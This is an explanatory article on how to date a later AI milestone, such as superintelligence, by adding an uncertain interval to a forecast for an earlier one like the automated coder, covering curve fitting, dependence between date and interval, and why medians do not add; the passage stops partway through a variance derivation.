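# Converting AI milestone forecasts by adding an interval: how the uncertainty carries over

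## Dating one AI milestone from another

An AI milestone forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outdoing the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Forecasters usually give the estimate as probabilities spread over many years. They forecast different milestones, so someone interested in one event often finds only a forecast for another. The usual solution is to add the estimated time between the two events to the published date.

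Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone and the most vaguely defined. It means, roughly, AI that can do almost everything, and people draw that line in very different places. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median date (with even odds of falling before or after) was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with a series of narrower milestones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to define that phrase before estimating the probability of the prediction at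 about 6%.

Nearer milestones are easier to date because forecasters have trends to extend. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project extended three trends to the point where AI takes over coding: the length of coding tasks AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates. For the period from then to superintelligence, the group relies instead on estimates of how fast AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the group's model less on takeoff (the period from automated AI research to superintelligence) than on arrival dates. He also expected to see little evidence about takeoff within the next year.

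Published forecasts often stop at a milestone before superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, covers the time up to automated AI research but not the time from there to superintelligence. The distributions on the AI Futures Project's home page are for the full automation of software engineering. A reader who wants a date for superintelligence has to add an estimate of the remaining time.

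### The conversion

The calculation has one line:

later date = earlier date + interval

A conversion takes an existing forecast for an earlier milestone and adds an interval, the time between the two milestones, to get a date for a later one.

In April 2025, Eli Lifland, who forecasts alongside Kokotajlo, dated AGI by adding a year to his forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. His median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so his median for AGI was 2031, as he recounts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

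That calculation is quick and may be good enough for a rough answer, but it uses a single number for each term, and Lifland was very unsure of both. In December 2025 he gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. For the time from there to superintelligence, he gave a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. The first set of numbers comes from his arrival distribution, which gives a probability to each possible date of the earlier milestone. The second comes from his interval distribution, which does the same for each possible length of time between the two milestones. A full conversion combines the two distributions to get one for the date of the later milestone.

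Forecasters who agree on nearly everything else can still disagree about the interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model with different settings. In a discussion of their April 2026 update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that Kokotajlo's settings put superintelligence one year after the automation of coding. Changing one of those settings, the rate at which AI improves at research taste, to Lifland's value lengthened the interval to 1.75 years.

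### Describing an uncertain quantity

A percentile is the value that a quantity has a given chance of falling below. Lifland's 10th percentile for the automation of coding was mid-2027, so he gave a 10% chance that it would come sooner. His 50th percentile, or median, was mid-2032. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile holds 80% of the probability, and many forecasters report it with the median. Others, such as Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, show the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose only half. In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a question about the wait for superintelligence, those two values were about 8 and 120 months, with a median of 30.

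A forecast's median year can differ from its mode, the single most likely year. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in 2027, one of the most likely single years in the forecasts behind it. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. When the project published new figures, the Guardian and several other newspapers compared them with the old modal year, although the new figures were either medians or the output of a model with every setting at its median. The AI Futures Project reasonably objected, since part of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic. A conversion can go wrong in the same way if somebody adds an interval to a modal year and treats the result as a median.

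The spread of a distribution is how wide it is, and it can be expressed as a standard deviation or as the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average. It is the square root of the mean of the squared distances from the average. If a forecaster gives even odds to 2028 and 2032, and no chance to any other year, the average is 2030 and the standard deviation is two years. On a bell curve (the normal distribution) with that standard deviation, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is a little over five years.

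Unlike a bell curve, which is symmetrical, forecasts of AI milestones are usually skewed, with a longer tail toward later dates. This is because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can be late by any amount. Lifland's 10th percentile, for example, was five years before his median, and his 90th was more than fifty years after it.

Forecasters often describe a skewed interval with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive, which suits an interval whose end cannot come before its beginning, and it has a long upper tail. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses it for most of the steps leading to the superhuman coder. One step is the time AI would need to go from doing the work at human cost and speed to running thirty times as many agents as there are human engineers,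 each thirty times as fast. Lifland put 80% of his probability between 1 and 48 months. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of two such bounds (the square root of their product), which is 6.9 months here, so each bound differs from the median by a factor of about seven.

The choice of measure matters for skewed quantities. In the same example, those bounds give an average of about 22 months, three times the median, and a standard deviation of about 64 months, which is larger than the 47-month width of the whole 80% range. The few very long cases in the upper tail greatly increase the standard deviation but hardly affect a percentile range.

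### When the date carries news about the interval

Two quantities are independent when learning one would leave a forecaster's probabilities for the other unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that superintelligence will follow the automation of coding within a year. If she would still say 40% whether she learned that automation had come in 2027 or in 2040, she treats the date and the interval as independent. If she would say 60% for 2027 and 20% for 2040, she treats them as dependent.

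Dependence is positive when early arrival goes with a short interval and late arrival with a long one, and negative when the pairing is reversed. The sign is easy to get backwards because people who write about AI mostly talk about fast and slow takeoff instead of short and long intervals. "Shorter timelines, faster takeoff" describes positive dependence, since a fast takeoff is a short interval. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also has positive dependence, though Kokotajlo was not sure that this was right.

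### Automated coder, superhuman coder, superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's terms recur in most of the published conversions, and their exact wording decides where an interval begins and ends.

An automated coder (AC) is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AC using 5% of the company's computing power, with no human coders, does the coding as fast as human coders would without AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

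A reader objected on the project's blog that no company faces such a choice. A company could spend a long time between the point where layoffs would ruin it and the point where it has already let its engineers go because they were not worth their pay. During that time, two forecasters could disagree about whether AC had arrived and have no way to settle it. The group conceded this weakness in its reply but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. If companies take a year to get from the first point to the second, the start of any interval that begins at AC is uncertain by about a year.

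The superhuman coder (SC) is the older and stricter milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic defined it as the point when an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described SC as "similar but somewhat stronger" than AC. A company should therefore reach AC first, so an interval estimated from SC is too short to add to a date for AC.

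The project's short description of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under its longer definition, an ASI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, measured in standard deviations of human ability. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI is twelve above that professional. The project adds a practical test: with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system could fill 95% of the remote jobs in the United States and do them at that level.

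The project's milestones between AC and ASI include an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls a top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. It now uses "AGI" in its charts to mean TED-AI. Lifland's extra year in April 2025 ran from SC to TED-AI, so his 2031 was a date for TED-AI, not superintelligence. Since August 2026 the project has also stated that its dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so any date derived from them is conditional on this too.

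### What decides the width of the answer

How much spread the interval adds to the later date depends on how wide its distribution is compared with that of the earlier milestone's arrival date, and published forecasts differ enormously on this. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC had an 80% range more than 57 years wide, while he gave a 60% chance that the interval from AC to superintelligence would last under three years. Most of his uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive therefore came from his uncertainty about AC, unless the remaining 40% of his interval distribution extended over decades.

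On Metaculus, by contrast, the interval was about twice as uncertain as the date it was added to. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability for the first "weakly general" AI ran from April 2026 to May 2031, about five years. For the wait from there to superintelligence, it ran from 9.46 to 135 months, more than ten years. Adding the two medians, 27 September 2027 and 32.8 months, gives June 2030, a single date that doesn't show this uncertainty. The two forecasts also came from different sets of forecasters, about 1,700 for the date and 332 for the wait.

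The ASI forecast also depends on how the interval is related to the AC date. Suppose AC will arrive in either 2028 or 2034, with even odds, and ASI will follow after either one year or five, also with even odds. If the AC date and the interval are independent, ASI arrives in 2029, 2033, 2035 or 2039, each with a chance of one in four. Under complete positive dependence, the short interval always follows the early date, so ASI arrives in 2029 or 2039. Under complete negative dependence, it arrives in 2033 or 2035. The probabilities for AC and for the interval are the same in all three cases, but the possible ASI dates are ten years apart under positive dependence and two years apart under negative dependence.

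## Preparing the arrival date and the interval

Forecasters seldom publish a distribution that others can compute with. They usually give a few percentiles or the chance of an event before one or two dates, and sometimes a chart. To convert a forecast, a reader has to turn these figures into complete distributions for the arrival date and the interval, and check that the two are compatible. Lifland's December 2025 forecast is a good example to work through because he gave numbers for both.

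### Fitting the arrival date

In decimal years, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for AC are 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that his AC median was about a year and a half later than its model's output of late 2030. Its April update described the same forecast as "early 2032", a few months earlier than the original figure.

No symmetric curve fits these numbers, because one centred at 2032.5 with its 90th percentile at 2085 would have its 10th percentile in 1980.

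The lognormal is the obvious next choice, with time measured from the start of 2026, two days after the forecast was made. Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. On a lognormal, the ratio of the 50th percentile to the 10th equals the ratio of the 90th to the 50th, but here the ratios are 4.3 and 9.1. A lognormal that passes through the 10th and 50th percentiles reaches 90% in 2054, three decades earlier than Lifland's forecast, and gives AC a 97% chance of arriving by 2085, compared with his 90%.

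This is a general weakness of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can pass through any two points but usually miss a third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same fault in earlier analyses of a large survey of AI researchers, the source of the 2047 median for machines outperforming humans at every task. Each respondent had given three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, to each set of three. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%.

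Part of the trouble came from how the analysts measured a bad fit. They minimised the squared difference between stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a move from 94% to 99% as no worse than a move from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

loss = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated for a date, q is the curve's probability for the same date, and the sum runs over all the stated points. This loss grows very large when a curve turns a 90% into a near certainty. He preferred to use flexible curves that pass through all three points. The change made little difference to the survey's combined results, where individual distortions mostly cancel out, but a conversion usually relies on one forecaster, whose distortions remain.

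A curve can meet three points if it has three adjustable numbers. The usual way to get a third is to let the lognormal start at some date other than the present. If L, M and U are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in years from now, the required starting point is:

start = (L × U − M²) / (L + U − 2M)

For Lifland's numbers, the starting date is 46.25 / 47.5, or 0.97 years, which falls in late December 2026. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a paper on combining experts' estimates, uses a closely related distribution, the shifted log-logistic. It can be symmetrical or skewed either way, and its parameters can be calculated directly from three percentiles. With Lifland's three percentiles, it has the same starting date.

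That starting date is a defect. Both curves put almost no probability on 2026 and then put Lifland's first 10% in the first half of 2027. In the same post, Kokotajlo, whose median for AC was late 2029, gave a 9% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2026. Lifland was less bullish, but nothing he published suggests that he thought 2026 was impossible and early 2027 was the most likely time.

A simpler repair is to join two lognormals at the median, one for the early half and one for the late half. To draw a random arrival date, take a number z from a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) and compute:

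- if z is negative: years from 2026 = 6.5 × 4.33^(z / 1.28)
- if z is positive: years from 2026 = 6.5 × 9.08^(z / 1.28)

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to its 90th percentile, and 4.33 and 9.08 are the two ratios found above. The density has a small step at the median, which is harmless in this kind of calculation. The table compares the candidates.

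| Curve | 25th percentile | 75th | 90th | 95th | Chance of AC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal through the 10th and 50th | 2029.0 | 2040.1 | 2054.2 | 2068.7 | 5% |
| Shifted lognormal | 2028.6 | 2046.0 | 2085.0 | 2140.0 | 0.2% |
| Shifted log-logistic | 2028.7 | 2044.9 | 2085.0 | 2156.1 | 0.7% |
| Two lognormals joined at the median | 2029.0 | 2046.8 | 2085.0 | 2136.3 | 5% |

The three curves that match all of Lifland's percentiles agree closely between those percentiles and diverge outside them. At the 99th percentile the two shifted curves are 360 years apart, and the shifted log-logistic has no finite average. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows the same problem for symmetrical, single-peaked beliefs, with three different curves that all pass through an expert's median and quartiles. The paper adds that experts can often state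 probabilities only to the nearest 0.05 or so, and that their uncertainty probably grows further into the tails.

A forecaster does not say how probability is spread beyond the last stated percentile, so it is safer not to assume a shape for that tail. The last 10% can stay as a single category, "after 2085 or never". The tail's shape has no effect on the chance of superintelligence by any date before 2085, because an AC that arrives after 2085 cannot lead to superintelligence before then. It does almost entirely determine the mean and standard deviation, which is a good reason to report percentiles for a forecast like this one.

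When many forecasts need fitting at once, a single family of curves is unlikely to suit them all. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when AI might have experiences of its own, used a sequential procedure to find a curve that matched each person's years and probabilities. These curves still come from the analyst rather than the respondent. Adamczewski notes that respondents to the survey he studied typed numbers into boxes and never saw the distributions that others later fitted to those numbers.

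### Fitting the interval

Lifland's interval forecast consists of two points, 30% by one year and 60% by three, which is exactly what a lognormal needs. Let m be the average of the logarithm of the interval and s its standard deviation. On a standard bell curve, 30% of the probability lies below −0.524 and 60% lies below 0.253, so:

- ln 1 = 0 = m − 0.524 s
- ln 3 = 1.099 = m + 0.253 s

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 1.099 = 0.778s, so s is 1.41 and m is 0.74. The median interval is e^0.74, or 2.1 years. The 90th percentile is e^(0.74 + 1.28 × 1.41), or nearly 13 years, and the 10th percentile is about four months.

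The median is fairly reliable because Lifland's figures place it between one and three years. The 90th percentile is less reliable because it is an extrapolation. If his 60% had been 55%, the same steps would give a median of 2.4 years and a 90th percentile of 21 years; with 65%, they would give 1.9 and 9. The choice of curve matters about as much. A Weibull distribution (a curve common in studies of how long machines last) through the original two points has almost the same median, 2.2 years, but a 90th percentile under 9 years. Anyone who quotes the upper end of a converted forecast should fit at least two curves.

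The way a forecaster states the numbers is a further reason for caution. Lifland gives dates for fixed probabilities when he forecasts arrival, but probabilities for fixed lengths of time when he forecasts the interval. The survey that Adamczewski studied used each form with half of the respondents, and the answers differed. When asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent said 20. When asked for the probability within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents who were asked about fixed years consistently gave later predictions.

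Lifland has thought about his numbers for far longer than a survey respondent, and he had a model's output to start from, so the effect on him may be small. Any effect would make his interval look long compared with his arrival date. A forecaster can check for it by answering in both forms. Someone who gives a 60% chance that the interval is under three years should also give three years as the 60th percentile.

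### The chance that it never happens

Some forecasts apply only if the event happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel of experts estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel, who have unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

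The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That percentile is halfway between the panel's 50th (2050) and 75th (2065), so a straight line between them puts the overall median in the middle of 2057, while a curve puts it in 2056. Including the 20% of futures in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 therefore moves the median six or seven years later.

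With a "never" share of n, the general rule is:

overall percentile p = conditional percentile p / (1 − n)

The panel's 20% for "never" includes arrival after 2100, so "never" here means "not within the period the question covers". On these figures, percentiles above the 80th have no date before 2100. If the "never" share were more than half, there would be no median date either. Since 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate questions, the combined distribution may not be one that any single panelist holds. It is still closer to the panel's view than 2050 alone would be.

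The interval needs its own probability of "never". AI might automate all the coding at a company and then stall permanently short of superintelligence, or people might stop it there. Suppose someone gives this a 10% chance and uses the panel's 80% chance that AGI ever arrives. The chance that superintelligence ever arrives is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so its overall median is the 69th percentile of its dates in the cases where it does arrive.

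Lifland's interval figures are consistent with an interval that never ends, but they don't determine its probability. They leave 40% for intervals of three years or more, and a lognormal treats all of those as finite. If "never" has a 10% probability, the curve has to cover only the other 90%, so it should pass through 30 / 90 = 33% at one year and 60 / 90 = 67% at three years. Its median is 1.7 years and its 90th percentile is just under 9 years. Across all cases, including those that never finish, the median is still 2.1 years because his two published figures are unchanged, but there is no longer a finite 90th percentile.

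A simulation should keep runs in which either event never happens in its total. Dropping them makes the result a forecast that assumes both events happen, and its dates will be too early if it is read as an unconditional forecast.

### Matching the conditions

The AI Futures Project's current dates assume full-speed progress with no government slowing it, but many other forecasts don't. The expert panelists, for example, were asked when most of them would agree that AGI exists, and that date would be later if governments slowed AI progress.

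Mixing the two kinds gives a number that is hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster expects AC in 2030 and superintelligence two years later if nobody intervenes. She thinks it equally likely that governments will slow AI down, in which case she expects AC in 2033 and superintelligence four years later. Her forecast for superintelligence is 2032 or 2037, with even odds. If a reader adds her overall interval of two or four years to the full-speed date of 2030, the result is 2032 or 2034. The 2034 date corresponds to a scenario where governments intervene only once AC arrives. That could happen, but she didn't forecast it, and the conversion leaves out the three-year delay to AC.

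The arrival date and the interval should either both assume full speed or both include the chance of a slowdown. If they assume full speed, the result should be labeled that way. Converting a full-speed forecast into an overall forecast requires estimates of how likely a slowdown is, when it would begin and how long it would last, rather than a general feeling that things might take longer.

Sometimes the condition itself is unclear. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that the group had given the question little thought and some of its members had assumed the opposite. It did not say which members, so nobody outside the group can tell whether Lifland's 2085 allows for decades of regulation or only for a technical dead end. His date and interval are less likely to conflict than if they had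 come from two sources, because he gave both in the same post.

The age of a date or interval also matters, because forecasters revise both. Between December and April, Lifland's AC median moved from 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group began to model the training of each new AI system explicitly, which lengthened its takeoffs somewhat, and he raised his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste, which tends to shorten them. Adding a December interval to an August date therefore combines two states of knowledge. Some published intervals are tied even more closely to their dates because they were estimated for a single assumed start year.

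### Matching the end points

The interval has to start at the same milestone the date refers to, and a shared label such as "AGI" does not guarantee that.

In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, two and a half years after his median for AC. His median for the interval from AC to superintelligence was 2.1 years. Adding that interval to his AC date gives the middle of 2034. Someone who takes his TED-AI date as the date of AGI and adds the interval to that gets early 2037, which is two and a half years too late because it counts the time from AC to TED-AI twice.

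These sums of medians also show why subtracting one published median from another is an unreliable way to estimate an interval. Subtraction gives 2.5 years from AC to TED-AI, which is longer than the 2.1 years Lifland's figures imply from AC to superintelligence. The mid-2034 date for superintelligence is also earlier than his date for TED-AI, even though TED-AI has to come first. His views may still be consistent, because medians of skewed quantities don't add or subtract the way single numbers do, and his arrival distribution is extremely skewed.

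METR's timelines model is a harder case because it treats coding and research taste as a single skill. Its author therefore reads the result as a date for either AC or the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that can do all of a company's AI research and make its human researchers obsolete. SAR comes after AC in the AI Futures Project's scheme. Lifland's interval fits if the date is for AC, but it is too long if the date is for SAR, because it includes the stage in which AI with full coding ability catches up with the best human researchers at choosing experiments. It is sensible to run the conversion both ways and report the difference.

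The expert panel forecast the year in which most of its members will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and it must be on sale. Experts may take a while to agree, and an AI company could have the system internally before selling it. An interval that starts when the capability first exists should therefore start earlier than the panel's date, by an amount the panel was not asked to estimate.

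### Removing dates already past

A forecast from December 2025 gives some probability to dates that have since gone by. If AC has not arrived by the day of the conversion, that probability has to go, and the rest has to grow to fill the gap:

new chance by date t = (old chance by t − old chance by today) / (1 − old chance by today)

The two joined lognormals put about 3% of Lifland's probability for AC before 1 October 2026. Removing it moves his median from the middle of 2032 to December 2032. The correction is usually small for a forecast less than a year old, but it grows quickly. If AC has not arrived by mid-2028, 20% of the distribution has to be removed and the median moves to early 2036. The median would then be about three and a half years later after two and a half years of waiting, so the remaining wait would be longer than it was at the start.

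This calculation assumes that forecasters have learned only that AC has not yet arrived, but in a few months they learn much more. Cutting off past dates could only have moved Lifland's median later, yet in April he moved it two years earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than he expected. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the group's uncertainty, an AI Futures Project author replied that on average it should. But the author said they might become less confident if AC came to seem further away, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years of the long right tail. A fresh forecast is therefore better than an old one with its past dates removed, and the cut-off is useful only when no fresh one exists.

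The "never" share grows in the same way. On the expert panel's figures, 40% of the total probability lies before 2050. If 2050 arrives without AGI, the 20% for "not before 2100" becomes 20 / 60, or 33%.

Once the earlier milestone has happened, the interval forecast also needs updating as time passes. Suppose AC arrives and a year goes by without superintelligence. That rules out intervals under one year, to which Lifland gave 30%. He gave 60% to intervals under three years, so the chance of superintelligence in the following two years is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 43%. His original 60% would now be too high for the three-year mark.

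## Adding the interval and measuring the spread

If the arrival date and the interval are independent, a rule called convolution gives the distribution of their sum. To find the probability that the later milestone falls in a particular year, list every combination of arrival date and interval that adds up to that year, multiply the two probabilities in each combination, and sum the products:

P(T = t) = Σ P(X = x) × P(D = t − x)

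X is the date of the earlier milestone, D is the interval and T is the date of the later milestone. The probability that T falls on a given date is a sum over every possible date x for the earlier milestone. The textbook chapter *Sums of Independent Random Variables* introduces the rule with a pair of dice. A total of 4 can come from 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. Each combination has probability 1/36, so the total has probability 3/36. For dates on a continuous scale, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

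Only the multiplication requires independence. *Limit Theorems*, another textbook chapter, shows this by splitting the calculation into two steps. First, the probability of a total is always the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that produce it, however the two quantities are related. The second step, multiplying P(X = x) by P(D = t − x) to get the probability of each combination, is correct only if the quantities are independent. If they are dependent, the second factor has to be the probability of that interval given that the earlier milestone arrived at x.

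### Three dates and three intervals

Suppose the automated coder (AC) will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2044, and superintelligence will follow one, three or nine years later. Each date and each interval has a probability of one third. Both lists are skewed, as real forecasts tend to be, with a bigger gap on the late side than on the early side.

| AC arrives in | Interval of 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
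|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2035 | 2041 |
| 2044 | 2045 | 2047 | 2053 |

If the date and the interval are independent, each of the nine dates in the table has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

The standard deviation is 6.8 years for the arrival date and 3.4 years for the interval, but only 7.6 years for the nine dates. Although the interval is half as uncertain as the arrival date, adding it raises the standard deviation by less than a year. The most extreme totals occur only when both quantities are extreme in the same direction, which seldom happens if they are independent. The latest arrival and the longest interval coincide in only one of the nine cases.

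People usually want the chance that something happens by a given date, and there is a version of the rule for that:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(X = x) × P(D ≤ t − x)

Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2031 only if AC arrives in 2028 and the interval is one or three years. The probability of this is 1/3 × 2/3, or 22%.

### Why the medians do not add

The median arrival is 2032 and the median interval is three years, which add up to 2035. But the median of the nine dates is 2037, with three dates before 2035 and five after.

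The two years come from the way the lists spread around their medians. Relative to the medians, AC arrives four years early, on time or twelve years late, and the interval is two years short, as expected or six years long. An early arrival with a long interval makes the total 6 − 4 = 2 years late, and a late arrival with a short interval makes it 12 − 2 = 10 years late, so both mixed cases are late. If the lists were symmetrical, with arrivals four years either side of 2032 and intervals two years either side of three, one mixed case would be two years early and the other two years late, and the median total would be 2035.

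Averages do add. The average arrival is 2034.7 and the average interval is 4.3 years, which sum to 2039, the average of the nine dates. Bernhardsson (2019) writes in *Why software projects take longer than you think* that "Means add, but medians do not." For three independent tasks, each lognormally distributed with a median of one week, he found that the median total time was 3.98 weeks. He also checked a dataset of real software estimates that he found online. The median project took exactly as long as its developers had predicted, but the average project took 1.81 times as long. He doubts that the dataset represents the whole industry, but it illustrates how someone can estimate every stage fairly and still get the total wrong.

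The effect is much larger for Lifland's December 2025 forecast, whose two medians add to the middle of 2034. The convolution can be computed by cutting his fitted arrival distribution (two lognormals joined at the median) into twenty equally likely slices, finding the chance for each slice that the fitted interval ends before a target date, and averaging the twenty chances. The average is below 40% for a target of mid-2034 and reaches 50% for a target of early 2038, about three and a half years later than the sum of the medians.

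This also explains why adding the medians gave a date for superintelligence earlier than Lifland's date for TED-AI, even though TED-AI has to come first. The convolution gives a date three years after the TED-AI date.

All this assumes that the date and the interval are independent. If earlier dates always go with shorter intervals, the medians do add. *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks* (Huang, 2025) restates a known result from actuarial mathematics: when two quantities rise together perfectly, each percentile of the total is the sum of the same percentiles of the parts. A forecaster who believes the date and the interval are linked this way can add Lifland's medians and get the middle of 2034, but must also add the 10th percentiles to each other and the 90th percentiles to each other, which gives a very wide range.

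### The same numbers in different pairings

The separate distributions of arrival dates and intervals do not determine which date goes with which interval. Puccetti and Wang (2015) describe a simple way to see this in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*. Here, the arrival dates go in one column and the intervals in another, and each row is equally likely. Reordering one column changes which interval goes with which date but leaves both distributions unchanged, so three dates and three intervals can be paired in six ways.

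The table below shows all six. It includes the correlation (ρ), which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The correlation ranges from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to +1.

| Intervals after 2028, 2032 and 2044 | Possible dates for superintelligence | Median | Standard deviation | ρ | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
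| 1, 3, 9 | 2029, 2035, 2053 | 2035 | 10.2 | +1.00 | 33% |
| 3, 1, 9 | 2031, 2033, 2053 | 2033 | 9.9 | +0.88 | 33% |
| 1, 9, 3 | 2029, 2041, 2047 | 2041 | 7.5 | −0.04 | 33% |
| 3, 9, 1 | 2031, 2041, 2045 | 2041 | 5.9 | −0.50 | 33% |
| 9, 1, 3 | 2033, 2037, 2047 | 2037 | 5.9 | −0.50 | 0% |
| 9, 3, 1 | 2035, 2037, 2045 | 2037 | 4.3 | −0.85 | 0% |
| Independent | the nine dates above | 2037 | 7.6 | 0 | 22% |

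The average date is 2039 in every row, but the median moves between 2033 and 2041.

Complete positive dependence, in the top row, raises the standard deviation from 7.6 to 10.2 years. In this example the interval is always half the time from 2026 to the arrival of AC, so each year's delay in AC delays superintelligence by a year and a half. Complete negative dependence, with intervals of 9, 3 and 1 years, lowers the standard deviation to 4.3 years. This is less than the 6.8 years for AC's arrival date alone, so a forecaster who held that view would be more certain about when superintelligence will arrive than about when AC will.

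The superintelligence date can vary less than the AC date because the interval is shorter when AC arrives later. AC in 2028 leads to superintelligence nine years later, in 2037, while AC in 2044 leads to it one year later, in 2045. A sixteen-year difference in the AC date therefore becomes an eight-year difference in the superintelligence date.

Someone deciding how urgently to prepare will probably care more about the last column than about the standard deviation. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 is 33% if the shortest interval goes with the earliest date, 22% if the two are independent and 0% if the longest interval goes with the earliest date. The order reverses at later dates, and by the end of 2045 the chances are 67%, 78% and 100%. Positive dependence makes very early and very late dates more likely and dates in between less likely.

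Lifland's fitted curves give nearly the same figures. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is 33% if the shortest intervals go with the earliest dates, 20% if interval and date are independent, and 0% if the longest intervals go with the earliest dates. The 0% depends on a perfect relationship, which is unrealistic, but his published numbers alone are compatible with any chance from zero to at least a third.

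The two rows with a correlation of −0.50 also have the same standard deviation, but one gives a 33% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 and the other gives none. The difference is that a three-year interval follows AC in 2028 in the first row, and a nine-year interval follows it in the second. Nothing else in the row affects the chance of an early date. To estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2031, it is therefore more useful to consider how long the interval would be if AC came very soon than to focus on the overall correlation.

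Averaging the six orderings with equal weight gives independence, because each of the nine combinations of date and interval appears in two of the six and so has a probability of 1/9. With more rows, a single reordering can come as close as desired to any relationship between date and interval, including independence, as Puccetti and Wang explain.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) shows that the total of two quantities is least spread out when they are perfectly opposed and most spread out when they are perfectly matched, with every other relationship falling in between. This ordering holds for the standard deviation and other measures of spread. This form of it applies whatever the two distributions look like, provided both quantities have a finite average, which the shifted log-logistic curve for Lifland's arrival date does not have.

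Huang proves that in the opposed case, if both distributions are symmetrical and the interval's is narrower throughout, the 90th percentile of the total is the 90th percentile of the date plus the 10th percentile of the interval. The width of the total's 80% range is then the width of the date's minus the width of the interval's, so a 25-year range for the date and an 8-year range for the interval would give a 17-year range for the later milestone. The rule fails in the three-date example because the lists are skewed. The earliest total, 2035, comes from the middle arrival date, and the median is 2037 instead of 2035.

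### The variance formula

The formula for standard deviations does not depend on the shape of the distributions. It uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

Take any one case, and let a be the distance of its arrival date from the average arrival date and b the distance of its interval from the average interval. Because averages add, the distance of the total from its own average is a + b. Its square is a² + b² + 2ab. Averaging over all cases turns a² into the variance of the date, b² into the variance of the interval and ab into a quantity called the covariance, which equals ρσXσD. The result is:

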